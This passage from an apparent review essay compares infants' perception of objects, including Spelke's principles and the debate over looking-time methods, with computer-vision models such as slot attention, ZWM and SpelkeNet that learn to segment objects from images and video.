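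Zhao, Kannala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* that removing surplus slots at the end is too late, because those slots have already taken patches from the remaining slots. Their method removes the surplus slots and then reruns the competition for patches among the rest. SSync merges whole groups of overlapping slots during training, and its ARI stays between 76.9 and 79.4 with 7, 11 or 15 slots.

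None of these rules defines what counts as one object. If one slot covers a dog's head and another its body, their regions hardly overlap, so a rule based on overlap will treat the dog as two objects. Zhao and colleagues group slots by how similar their contents are, which might join the head and body but might also merge two identical cups.

There may be no single correct way to divide a scene into objects. SAVi handles this by taking a rough hint about where the objects are in the first frame. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* reports that the same trained model can track either whole objects or their parts, depending on the hint. This lets an engineer choose the level of detail, but it also means that the person giving the hint partly decides what counts as one object. Infants in the rod and foam-disc experiments had no such help.

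Slots can also group parts of an image by the wrong property. Locatello and colleagues state that "Slot Attention does not know about objects per-se", and that whether it groups by object, colour or region depends on the training task. Their tests show that colour is not essential. The score on a greyscale version of the simple solids was 98.5, almost the same as in colour. It was lower, at 69.4, for white shapes on a black background, where overlapping shapes differ only in outline. On another set of images, one training run in five divided the picture into stripes. The researchers left that run out of the average, noting that its high training error would have identified the failure.

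Using DINO's embeddings makes the grouping depend less on colour but more on what kind of thing each object is. Bock and colleagues acknowledge that their model, like earlier ones, tends to put several people into a single slot. Their best model scores 45.5 on COCO when each true region covers a whole class, such as all the people in a photograph, and 34.8 when each covers one individual. Merging surplus slots can sometimes help separate individuals. In a photograph that Chatzisavvas and colleagues show, DINOSAUR put two people and part of a boat in one slot, and the version trained with merging separated the people.

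### What slots share with the infant principles

Competition between slots resembles one half of Spelke's principle of cohesion, namely that no surface point lies on two objects at once. In a slot model, the weights for each patch add up to 1, and assigning each patch to the slot with the highest weight produces regions that don't overlap.

The other half, connectedness, is missing, because nothing in the four steps requires a slot's patches to touch one another. The network does receive each patch's position, and Locatello and colleagues found that it divided scenes much less well without this information, but knowing the positions only makes nearby patches easier to group. Moon and Heo counted the separate pieces in the regions assigned to slots on MOVi-C. SlotContrast, with eleven slots, produced an average of 33.2 pieces per frame, or about three per slot, compared with 6.27 for the true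 regions. SSync reduced the number to 8.79 by training slots to agree with their neighbours, which adds something like connectedness afterwards.

Slot models also have no built-in principles of solidity or contact. Each slot covers an area of the image, and two areas that never overlap can still belong to bodies that pass through each other in depth. SAVi's predictor can learn how one slot's contents affect another's, but its design doesn't stop it from learning that one ball can move another without touching it. Slot models would have to learn these principles from their training videos.

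SAVi comes closest to the infant results because its training on optical flow favors grouping things that move together. However, the infants in the swinging chair discounted movement in the image. Models trained on still photographs have no motion to learn from, so they must group patches by position and appearance, which three-month-olds barely use.

Slots are also less selective than infants. In the robot study, the model assigned a slot to the table as readily as to the cube, and nothing in the method would prevent it from assigning one to a heap of sand, though eight-month-olds could not keep count of such heaps. This fits Green's permissive view of object files better than the view that object files track only solid bodies.

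### Whether networks need slots

If the aim is only to outline objects, engineers now have better tools than slot models. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared slot models with two large segmentation models, HQES and SAM, which learn from images with outlines already marked. They tested the models on MOVi-C and the more crowded MOVi-E, and scored overlap as before.

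| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

The fine-tuned DINOSAUR had been trained on scenes from these collections, while HQES and SAM had not. HQES used only 151,000 training images, so the quantity of data does not explain its lead. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is a largely solved problem. They also find little evidence for benefits that researchers often claim for slots, such as learning from fewer examples.

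The result means less for the comparison with infants, because segmentation models have seen many thousands of outlines showing what to count as one thing, which infants never see. Rubinstein and colleagues accept that a model of human perception should learn only from what a child could plausibly receive. They add that this need not be limited to unlabeled still images, since infants also have motion and depth, as Spelke's work shows. SAVi and VideoSAUR are therefore fairer comparisons than SAM, though neither finds objects nearly as well.

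Slots might still be useful for tasks other than outlining objects. Li and colleagues trained the same control program on different descriptions of the camera image to make a simulated robot arm move a cube to a destination, then tested it with the cube and destination in new places. The arm placed the cube successfully in 55.0 per cent of trials with SPOT's slots, compared with 32.6 per cent with a single DINO summary of each image and 31.7 per cent with a coarse grid of sixteen DINO patches.

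The coarse grid used more vectors than the slots did, so the number of vectors alone cannot explain the difference. But the grid also discarded most of the 196 patches. The version that kept all 196 succeeded in only 1 per cent of trials, but memory limits had forced Li and colleagues to reduce it to a single frame and one action at a time, so there is still no fair test of slots against the full image. Slots also did poorly on a harder task, stacking one cube on another, with a success rate of 5.3 per cent. The arm often hid the cube as it approached, and SPOT has no memory of earlier frames.

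Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) report a less favourable result in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their program uses slots to predict the outcome of each possible action and then plans ahead. On two simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat other programs that use slots. But it did only about as well as EfficientZeroV2, which plans in much the same way from an undivided description of the scene, so slots were adequate for these tasks but not necessary.

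Two earlier models are more directly relevant to the infant experiments, because their designers built object representations into them and then showed them impossible events. Smith, Mei and colleagues, including Spelke, described the first, ADEPT, in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019). One part of ADEPT picks out the objects in each frame and estimates their rough shape, position and movement. A physics engine, a program that simulates solid bodies, then works out where they could go next. ADEPT's measure of surprise is high when the next frame is improbable given those simulations, as when an object fails to reappear from behind a screen. Because its designers supplied both the objects and the physics, ADEPT shows that such knowledge is enough to produce surprise at the right events, but not how an infant or a network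 might acquire it.

PLATO, a model that Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) presented in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, compresses each object into a separate code and learns to predict how the codes will change. It has no physics engine and learns from simulated videos of ordinary events. Piloto and colleagues tested it on five concepts, including continuity and solidity, and its prediction error was higher for impossible events than for matching possible ones on all five. It needed only about 28 hours of training video. A version trained on the same videos, but with a single code for the whole scene, did much worse.

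This is the best evidence that separate places for objects help a network learn how objects behave. However, the simulator supplied a mask for each object and tracked it from frame to frame, so PLATO did not have to find the objects itself. A slot model that breaks objects into fragments, or puts two people in one slot, would give the predictor much poorer input. The version without object codes also failed after training on only a small, artificial set of videos, so a larger network might still learn the same things from ordinary video without slots.

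## The view that objects can be learned by predicting video

On this view, any general learner that gets good enough at predicting video will end up grouping the parts of each object, even if its designers gave it no object slots and no principles about bodies. Most of a video barely changes over a quarter of a second. When someone pushes a cup across a table, each frame looks like the one before it with the cup slightly further along. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* that one can forecast the next frame well by copying large pieces of the last one to nearby places, and that these pieces correspond to things that move independently. A network that cuts the cup in half, or treats it as part of the table, will make larger errors than one that moves the cup as a whole.

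*Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) had already used motion to teach a network to divide still images. It defined a "Spelke object", named after Elizabeth Spelke, as a collection of physical stuff that moves together under everyday actions. More precisely, two pieces belong to the same Spelke object if any action that keeps one moving makes the other move almost exactly with it.

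Their training rule follows from this definition. If one point in a video moves and another doesn't, the two probably belong to different objects. If neither moves, the video gives no evidence. Points that move in step usually belong to the same object, but a robot arm and the lid it carries also move in step. To separate them, the network first learns to recognize the arm, which often moves alone. The training program then discounts the arm's motion and treats whatever else is moving as a separate object.

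That network still had stages designed for grouping, including a competition between candidate objects, so it doesn't show that prediction is enough. The same research group at Stanford later dropped those stages and kept only a predictor.

### What different kinds of training reward

What a self-supervised network learns about objects depends on the task its designers set. DINO, the image network behind several slot models, learns by matching altered copies of a picture, made for instance by cropping it in different ways or changing its colours. A "student" network processes one copy and a "teacher" network another. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how training aligns their outputs using clusters that develop during training. This rewards features that stay the same across the alterations, so the network should represent a crop of a cup's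 handle and a crop of its rim as parts of a cup. But it also represents two identical cups in the same way, and nothing in the task depends on how cups move.

V-JEPA is trained to predict the embeddings of hidden regions of a video from the visible regions. Any knowledge of what usually appears together or in sequence, including how things move, helps with this task. But the task does not constrain how the model stores that knowledge, so the model need not keep information about motion separate from information about colour and shape.

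*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, April 2026) describes a network, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), trained on a task that does require this. Each training example is a pair of frames taken between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, and each frame consists of 1,024 patches (32 × 32). The network receives all of the earlier frame but only about 102 randomly chosen patches of the later one, and has to predict the pixels of the other 922. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels.

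The network needs both frames to predict the missing patches. It has to take colour and texture from the earlier frame, because the later frame has too few visible patches to show what the missing ones look like. It has to infer what moved, and how far, from those visible patches, since the earlier frame can't show what happened next. Suppose one of them shows a piece of the cup's rim 20 pixels to the left of where it was. The best prediction will usually move the rest of the cup 20 pixels to the left too, and leave the table where it was. To predict this, the network must have learned which other patches move with the rim.

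Bear and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a forerunner of ZWM that was given patches covering only about 1 per cent of the later frame. They revealed the patches one at a time to see how the prediction changed. In a clip of a horse and rider, one patch of background was enough for the network to reproduce the camera's sideways movement. A second patch set the position of the horse and rider together, and further patches adjusted details such as the horse's legs. The network thus moved the horse and rider as a unit, and Spelke's principles would also group them together.

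Aw and colleagues measured how much information so few patches carry. They kept a fifth of the later frame hidden throughout and scored ZWM's predictions only on that part. Across 100 clips, revealing 10 of the 1,024 patches cut the error by 65 per cent, and revealing a tenth of all the patches cut it by 90 per cent.

They also trained the same network with both frames masked equally, to test whether the uneven masking mattered. With 90 per cent of each frame hidden, its accuracy at judging which of two points was farther away fell from 94.2 to 71.8 per cent, and it became worse at following points from frame to frame. Its average IoU for outlining objects hardly changed, falling from 0.496 to 0.479. With only 45 per cent of each frame hidden, the IoU fell to 0.213. Hiding nearly all of the later frame therefore seems to matter most for outlining objects, while seeing the whole of the earlier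 frame matters more for judging depth and movement.

### From a copied patch to a virtual poke

Since a predictor of this kind has no slots, researchers need some way to find out which pixels it groups together. Bear and colleagues do this by inventing some motion:

1. They take a still image as the earlier frame and choose a patch, say on the handle of a cup.
2. They make a later frame that is blank except for a copy of that patch, shifted slightly.
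3. The network fills in the rest of the later frame.
4. They measure the optical flow between the original image and the filled-in one. Every pixel that has moved belongs to the same segment as the chosen patch.

The same network can supply the optical flow. The researchers add a small mark to a point in the earlier frame, run the prediction with and without it, and see where the mark turns up. They call the approach Counterfactual World Modeling because the network predicts what would happen if a stationary object moved. This is useful because most objects in a real video are not moving, and those that are may be moving along with a hand, the camera or each other. In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023) refined the outline by shifting more patches inside the region found so far and running the prediction again. They then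 shifted a patch outside that region to find the next object.

A shifted patch could mean that the cup moved or that the camera did. To separate the two, Bear and colleagues trained a version of their network that also received readings from the camera's motion sensor, and they could then set those readings to zero. Aw and colleagues instead hold the corners of the picture in place, which leads ZWM to treat the camera as still. Animals get comparable information from the inner ear and from the commands they send to their muscles. The infants in Spelke's swinging chair must have used similar information.

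Copying a patch may also give the network a picture unlike any it has learned from, because a real cup that slides into shadow gets darker but the copied patch does not. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) replaced the copied patch with an arrow that gives the displacement of a single point, such as "this point moves 10 pixels to the right". In this method, the virtual poke, their model SpelkeNet receives an image and the arrow and predicts displacements for the rest of the image.

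SpelkeNet gives a probability for each possible displacement at each location, much as a language model gives a probability for each possible next word. Before any poke, the researchers add up the probabilities of all sizeable displacements at each location. The resulting map is high for cups and plates and low for walls and sky, so it shows where a poke is worth trying. They then poke the chosen point in several directions and give every other point *u* a score:

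score(*u*) = (1/R) Σ_r f_r · d_r(*u*)

Here R is the number of pokes, f_r is the displacement applied in poke r, and d_r(*u*) is the displacement the model then predicts at *u*. The dot multiplies the two horizontal components, multiplies the two vertical ones, and adds the products. The result is positive when *u* moves the same way as the poke, negative when it moves the opposite way, and zero when it stays still or moves at right angles to the poke. Otsu's method, a standard procedure, then finds the cut-off that best splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and the high group is the segment.

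Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of a household robot clearing a table. The robot has to take into account that moving a plate also moves its contents, and that a napkin lying on the plate can be picked up separately. Suppose the researchers poke the near rim of the plate 10 pixels to the right and then 10 pixels to the left. The displacements below are invented for illustration.

| Point | Plate poked right | Plate poked left | Dot products | Score |
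|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far rim of the plate | 9 right | 9 left | 90 and 90 | 90 |
| Napkin on the plate | 8 right | 8 left | 80 and 80 | 80 |
| Glass beside the plate | 3 right | 3 right | 30 and −30 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The cut-off falls between 0 and 80, so the segment consists of the plate and the napkin. Poking in more than one direction helps, as the glass illustrates, because SpelkeNet sometimes predicts movement unrelated to the poke. Such movement tends to cancel out because it doesn't reverse when the poke does.

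If they poke the napkin instead, its far corner moves 9 pixels with each poke and the plate moves only 1, which gives scores of 90 and 10. The segment is then the napkin alone.

The napkin therefore belongs to the plate's segment, but not vice versa. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked an object at the bottom of a real stack, SpelkeNet's segment likewise included everything the object supported. Under Chen and colleagues' earlier definition, however, the napkin and the plate are two objects because a hand can move the napkin without the plate. Bear and colleagues had suggested separating such objects by shifting a patch on the lower one while holding a patch on the upper one still. But whoever places the second patch must already suspect that there are two objects. Bear and colleagues also note that infants are almost a year old before they expect two motionless toys, one resting on the other,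 to be able to move separately. A model that keeps the plate and napkin together may therefore be closer to a young infant than one that separates them.

### Why many futures are better than an average

The earlier predictors, and ZWM after them, make a single forecast. Because training penalizes squared error, that forecast tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose someone moves the hand of a person in a photograph 10 pixels to the right. The rest of the person might stay still or move with the hand, and the average of those two outcomes shows a faint torso in each position. Optical flow is hard to measure in such a blurred image and can spread to whatever is nearby. Venkatesh and colleagues found that the older method often merged neighbouring objects for this reason.

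SpelkeNet instead generates several complete futures for each poke. In tests, Venkatesh and colleagues used eight poke directions, generated three futures for each, and only then averaged the predicted displacements. An average displacement, such as 5 pixels for the torso, is still usable, whereas averaging two pictures may not produce a usable picture.

Separate futures also preserve information about which parts move together. Suppose the torso and legs both move 10 pixels in half of the futures and both stay still in the other half. Each moves 5 pixels on average. The averages would be the same if the torso and legs each moved in half of the futures independently, so only the individual futures show whether they move together. SpelkeNet keeps each future consistent by filling in the displacements in sequence, so its prediction for the legs depends on the one it has already made for the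 torso. To find all the objects in a picture without a person choosing where to poke, the researchers compare how points move across all the futures.

However, SpelkeNet is a less convincing example of learning without help than ZWM. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 7,000 hours of video. The displacements it learned to predict came from SeaRAFT, a program trained on examples labeled with the correct displacements. ZWM learns from pixels alone, but as a result its predictions are blurred when the future is uncertain.

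### Whether a child sees enough

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on BabyView, which contains 868 hours of video from head cameras worn by 34 children. Most of it shows daily life at home for children aged about five months to three years, and about 100 hours come from older children at a preschool. At ten waking hours a day, 868 hours is roughly three months of experience. They also trained a version on 132 hours of video, or about two weeks of waking life, from one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months.

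The model trained on recordings from all 34 children did about as well as specialized programs that had learned from labelled examples. On a test of following points between two frames of real video, the smaller of its two versions placed 61.6 per cent of points correctly, averaged over five margins of error from 1 to 16 pixels, while SeaRAFT, one of the specialized programs, placed 58.7 per cent. The model trained on one child's recordings performed similarly on most tasks. So did versions that went through that child's recordings only once, in order of age, with the clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. This training is closer to a child's own experience, which happens once and in order.

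The table compares ZWM with two other self-supervised networks that Aw and colleagues trained on the same 868 hours. Guessing would give 50 per cent on the depth test.

| Network | Following points (%) | Which point is farther (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ZWM | 61.6 | 94.2 |
| DINOv3 | 34.9 | 72.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 21.5 | 68.0 |

These are recent versions of DINO and V-JEPA. Neither has a built-in way to perform the tests without further training, so Aw and colleagues matched each patch in one picture to the patch with the most similar embedding in the other. Some of ZWM's lead comes from its own method for reading out answers, which compares predictions with and without a small change to the input. When Aw and colleagues used the matching method on ZWM instead, it followed 52.6 per cent of points, still well ahead of the other two.

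ZWM was only slightly better than DINOv3 at outlining objects, with an IoU of 0.50 against 0.48, while V-JEPA 2 reached 0.37. The comparison slightly favors DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, because Aw and colleagues chose the network layer and cut-off that gave each its best score on the test images. Even so, learning to predict motion seems to be only one way to get the outlines of objects from a child's view of the world. V-JEPA 2 was also far more sensitive to its training data. After training on its usual, much larger collection of videos, it scored almost perfectly on a test of how a hand moves objects, but it failed the test after training on the children's videos.

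Aw and colleagues then tested ZWM at intervals during training and noted when it had made 80 per cent of its total improvement on each ability. The model reached that mark after 4.6 per cent of training for judging relative depth, 8.7 per cent for predicting what a hand would do to an object, 17.4 per cent for following points, and 69.8 per cent for outlining objects.

If this order is right, it doesn't fit well with Spelke's argument that a learner must pick out objects before it can learn how they behave. ZWM could predict the effects of a push while its outlines were still poor. But Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is and how it is scored. Given the statistical uncertainty, ZWM could have reached the mark for following points anywhere between 5 and 64 per cent of the way through training, and its outlining was still improving when training stopped.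 A model can also predict roughly where a pushed cup will go without getting the cup's edges right.

ZWM also bears on Spelke's other argument, that infants who learned from experience would grasp gravity before continuity. Two frames are too few to test continuity, but the trained model's hand-and-object predictions were more accurate for cohesion than for support, although it had presumably seen many things resting on tables. This suggests that a learner without innate principles could acquire cohesion more readily than support, as infants seem to. However, these scores come from the end of training, so they don't show which the model learned first.

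It is hard to explain infants' abilities with any of this video because it comes from children older than the infants in the rod and foam-disc experiments. The BabyView recordings start at about five months, and those of the single child at nine months. The model therefore learned from the experience of children who could already do what it is supposed to explain. Older infants sit up, handle things and turn their heads toward what interests them, so their videos may be much more informative than a newborn's view.

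Young infants also see less detail and colour than a camera records. Cai and colleagues imitated this by training networks on images that began blurred and nearly grey, then gradually became sharp and colourful. They also trained the networks to represent neighbouring frames in similar ways. Networks trained this way before ordinary training recognized objects and judged depth better than networks with ordinary training alone, including when the videos came from an infant's head camera. Poor early vision may therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems, although the tests did not measure whether the networks could find the boundaries of objects.

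### Mixed results from other studies

Other researchers have used SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) write in *Objects Before Words* that 2024 work by Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake provided early evidence that networks with little built-in structure can learn high-level visual features from a child's view. Such features can help a network recognize a cup, but that doesn't show that the network treats the cup as a separate body.

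In December 2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reported that a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam performed at chance on IntPhys 2, a set of paired possible and impossible videos. The model picked out the impossible event 50 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. A larger V-JEPA 2 model reached only 52 per cent after training on more than 1.73 million hours of video, over 3,600 times as much. A different kind of network trained on SAYCam scored 53 per cent, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54 per cent. The researchers conclude that changing the amount or source of the video may not be enough for such models, and suggest that infants also learn from their own movements.

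This conflicts with the ZWM results less than it appears to. Many IntPhys 2 videos require a model to track objects that go out of sight, whereas Aw and colleagues deliberately left such events out of their tests. Both studies also found that V-JEPA's training does poorly on children's video, but they don't establish whether the video or the training task is at fault. ZWM learned about depth and movement from the children's video without any record of the children's actions, so the task seems to matter more for those abilities. No comparable model has yet shown the same for objects that go out of sight.

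Silva and colleagues (June 2026) asked instead whether it helps to give a network objects in advance. Their networks learned words by pairing adults' speech with video from one child's camera. The basic version compared each utterance with a whole frame. Their own version, BabyMind, first picked out regions, linked them across a few frames into something like object files, and compared the utterance with those. When the networks had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, BabyMind was right 72.8 per cent of the time and the basic version 70.2 per cent.

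The largest gains were for things that are often small or surrounded by clutter. Accuracy rose from 29 to 42 per cent for "basket" and from 26 to 39 for "foot", but fell from 86 to 75 for "ball". Silva and colleagues report only one training run of each network, so the overall advantage might shrink or grow if they repeated the training. But removing the object-based part of the training brought the score back down to 70.3 per cent.

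This is evidence that having objects makes words easier to learn, but not that objects must be innate. BabyMind's regions came from a program similar to SAM, which had to be trained on marked outlines. Regions found by virtual pokes might work just as well.

### What the successful models were still given

ZWM is the best evidence so far against the claim that object principles cannot be learned. It starts with patches, learns which ones move together, and can then outline objects in pictures it was not trained on. A learner can therefore find the regularities that reveal objects without already representing objects. This doesn't show that infants learn the same way, and ZWM covers only part of Spelke's list. It can learn about cohesion and some effects of contact, but it cannot follow an object behind a screen because it receives only two frames, less than half a second apart.

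ZWM, too, started with some built-in structure. Its designers divided each picture into patches and labelled every patch with its position. They chose a gap between frames short enough that most things shift without changing much, and hid most of the later frame so that the network had to learn about motion. They also wrote the procedures that turn its predictions into answers. For example, the procedure for outlining an object shifts a patch by 25 to 35 pixels in each of eight directions, holds the corners still, measures what else moves and applies a cut-off.

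Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their position as "architectural nativism". They say the network's layout, its way of learning and these procedures stand in for what evolution supplies, while everything the network knows about the world comes from experience. They regard the result as a challenge to theories that infants have many innate concepts. But Spelke's list is short, and one item on it resembles a rule that ZWM's designers supplied. The network learned which patches move together, but the procedure for reading out segments contains the rule that things moving together count as one object. A different rule would give different objects. When Aw and colleagues instead grouped the same network's patches by the similarity of their embeddings, the IoU fell from 0.50 to 0.42.

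A defender of learning could reply that infants have a practical reason to adopt such a rule. Anyone who wants to pick up a cup needs to know what will come with it, which is what a poke predicts. Aw and colleagues suggest that future models might learn which pokes to try, and that researchers could compare these with the hand and head movements recorded in BabyView. Reaching could teach infants the rule, since every grasp is a real poke with a visible result. But infants do not usually reach for things with much success until about four months, and the three-month-olds in the foam-disc experiment already treated a figure as a single body.

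## The view that surprise does not show that objects are represented

Sceptics in both fields deny that longer looking, or higher prediction error, is evidence that an infant or a model represents objects. Researchers who disagree about where object units come from usually accept that it is. Suppose a cup goes behind a box, and when someone lifts the box nothing is there. An infant who represents the cup should be surprised. But an infant might also be surprised after learning only that a white patch that vanishes at the edge of a brown one usually reappears when the brown one moves away. That infant knows how a picture tends to change, but need not have any idea that one thing existed throughout. A video model could make the same prediction in the same way.

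### Features instead of objects

In *Why Not Just Features?*, Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020) develop this idea for infants. They use "feature" for any difference an infant can perceive, including a colour, an edge, a sound or a movement. Features combine into patterns, and infants learn how these patterns change during events that adults would call hiding, colliding or containing. On this account, infants expect one pattern to follow another but never expect a particular number of objects.

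Hildebrandt and colleagues respond to a 2019 model by Maayan Stavans, Renée Baillargeon and others, in which infants have two systems. An object-file system counts objects by their location or by very broad categories, such as human and non-human. A physical-reasoning system also uses size, colour and pattern if the infant has learned that these matter in that type of event. The table shows how many objects each system registers behind a screen, and what infants seem to expect.

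| What the infant sees | Object-file count | Physical-reasoning count | Infants expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object that goes in and out of view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two objects in view at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two objects of different broad kinds, one at a time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two objects of one broad kind, one at a time | 1 | 2 | No number |
| Two objects of one broad kind, tested while the event is still going on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
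| Two objects of one broad kind, with one left in view | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The physical-reasoning count matches infants' expectations in five of the six cases. The object-file count matches in only three, and in those the two counts are the same. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that object files add nothing to the explanation. They also argue that the physical-reasoning system doesn't need to represent objects, because it could function the same way using patterns of features.

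One well-known result seems to rule out this view. Two identical yellow ducks appear in turn, one from behind each of two screens, and nothing crosses the gap between the screens. Infants look longer if the screens then lift to reveal only one duck. The ducks look the same, so it seems infants must have counted them by location. Hildebrandt and colleagues reply that a scene with two screens has more edges than a scene with one, and an infant could learn how scenes with such a gap usually turn out. They point out that a video camera records everything needed to tell the two scenes apart without representing a duck. They also cite neural networks that predict the next frame of a video from features alone, though they don't claim that infants work the same way.

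The philosopher Stephen Butterfill compares an object file to a pin that a haulage company moves around a map to follow one of its trucks. Hildebrandt and colleagues also object to object files on philosophical grounds, arguing that someone can assign a pin to a truck only if they can already pick out that truck and recognize it as the same one later. Object files would then presuppose the ability they are meant to explain.

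The account's flexibility is also its main weakness. Two objects always look different from one, so a theorist can find some feature to explain any result afterwards. The account also has trouble explaining the fourth row of the table. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that infants fail there because they have not learned what follows when a small blue ball goes behind a screen and a large red one comes out, but infants succeed with the same kinds of change in the last two rows. Hildebrandt and colleagues also claim that the failure shows that infants cannot individuate objects. It does not show this, because if two balls are never in view together, their places and paths leave open whether there are two balls or one that changes.

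If infants rely on familiar changes, as this account holds, they should succeed only with the kinds of event they have had time to learn. *Infants can use temporary or scant categorical information to individuate objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that fits this prediction poorly, since temporary or scant information can hardly be familiar.

A second prediction concerns objects that look the same. Hildebrandt and colleagues propose giving a child several identical toy fire engines, only one of which has a working siren. After playing with them, the child chooses between two storage boxes, one of which has compartments that keep the toys apart when someone shakes it. A child who understands that the engine with the siren could get mixed up with the others should prefer the compartments, whereas a child who tracks only features has no reason to, because the engines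 look the same. Preferring the compartments would be good evidence that a child grasps numerical identity, but the task requires planning far beyond a five-month-old, so a young child's failure would show little.

### The dispute over looking time

Other sceptics object to the method itself. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, compares it with simpler uses of looking time. When newborns look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, concluding that they can tell the faces apart requires little inference beyond the data. Interpreting habituation results requires further assumptions about learning and memory. Interpreting violation-of-expectation results also requires the assumption that infants notice the one aspect of a busy scene that the experimenter cares about. Paulus argues that such scenes contain too many other features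 for any set of control conditions to cover.

Infants' preferences also shift from familiar objects to new ones with longer exposure. Margoni and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. At six and a half months, infants showed the same preferences after 5 and 15 seconds. Infants differ widely in how quickly they make this switch, so Paulus doubts that researchers can predict which preference a group will show.

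Margoni and colleagues answer with experiments that have no familiarization. In one, infants of four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air, where it stayed put. They looked longer at the floating box, but not if the hand kept hold of it. The drawbridge experiment also supports their answer, because at three and a half months only infants who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible full swing. If infants looked longer because they were still taking in a familiar motion, those who habituated slowly should have shown the effect most strongly.

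Critics also suspect that the results come from small, noisy samples. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by combining 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a new but expected event than at the last familiar one, and 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at the expected one. They looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 studies. One statistical check suggested that some studies with unfavourable results had gone unpublished, but another did not. Correcting for missing studies reduced the effect from 0.29 to 0.17 standard deviations, which is small but reliably above zero.

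If infants looked longer at new-looking events and at unexpected events because of a single response to visual change, the same conditions should strengthen both effects. Instead, full habituation increased infants' response to the new-looking event but not to the unexpected one. Younger infants responded more strongly to the unexpected event, but age made no reliable difference to the response to the new-looking one. This is good evidence that infants have expectations as well as a preference for novelty. However, most of the 76 studies were about people and other agents rather than inanimate objects. Also, an infant who expected only patterns of features would still look longer when a pattern broke.

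Evidence from other measures is more mixed. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, habituated six-month-olds to an object, then either showed them a new one or secretly switched the object for another. Looking time rose in both cases, so looking time could not separate novelty from a violated expectation. But the infants looked towards other people more after the secret switch, which suggests that they distinguished the two.

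Studies of pupils, which widen with surprise, have given less support. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) reports that the pupils of 18-month-olds responded when hidden objects violated expectations, but those of 10-month-olds did not. A 2025 study of infants aged 9 to 10 months found, in the words of its title, *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*.

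Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why a competent infant might fail a test, including tiredness, events that move too fast, and too many or too few trials. Some of these have experimental support. For instance, after watching similar events in which a ball fitted into its container, infants of six and a half months did not notice when the ball was too wide to fit. They did notice once the experimenters changed the earlier events. Without such a follow-up, though, researchers can defend a theory against almost any failed replication by choosing an excuse from a long list.

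### Whether infants see objects or think about them

A more moderate criticism accepts that infants represent objects but denies that this amounts to knowledge or thought. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, suggests that Spelke's principles may belong to mid-level vision, the processes that turn edges and colours into surfaces and objects before the viewer thinks about them. An adult watching a magician may see a coin pass through a table while knowing that it did not. Infants might likewise see the world as made of solid, lasting objects without having beliefs about them.

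Scholl's main evidence is that findings about infants keep predicting findings about adult vision, and the reverse. After experiments showed that infants have trouble keeping count of sand, researchers found that adults have trouble following things that pour. For objects that split, the finding about adults came first and prompted the experiment with infants. Infants also pay special attention to an object's width when it goes into a container, and adults are better at noticing a change in size if it affects whether something will fit.

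Spelke once held that people divide the world into things by thinking, but she has since said that this was wrong. She now places core knowledge, her term for these early systems, between perception and belief. One of her reasons is that infants' representations of objects last after the infants stop seeing them, but Scholl replies that adults' object files can also last at least eight seconds. A more serious difficulty for Scholl is that the words people use for objects can affect how infants track them, whereas mid-level vision is supposed to be largely unaffected by language. If Scholl is right, longer looking can still be evidence that infants represent objects, but not that they reason about them.

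### Agreement between looking, reaching and searching

Defenders of the method, including Stahl and Kibbe (2022), argue that it measures what researchers intend it to. The case is stronger when infants' actions match their looking. Five-month-olds' reaching, for example, follows the same boundaries between objects as their looking.

Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, devised a search task for infants of 10 to 12 months. Infants see one or two objects go into a box they can reach into but not see into. The experimenters measure how long infants keep reaching into the empty box. An infant who has kept count should reach very little once every object is out, but persist if one seems to remain. The infant feels an empty box in both cases, so an eye-catching final display can't explain the difference. In the first four rows of the table, searching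 and looking indicate the same expectations. Hildebrandt and colleagues reply that the events before the search still differ in their features, which could also guide a search.

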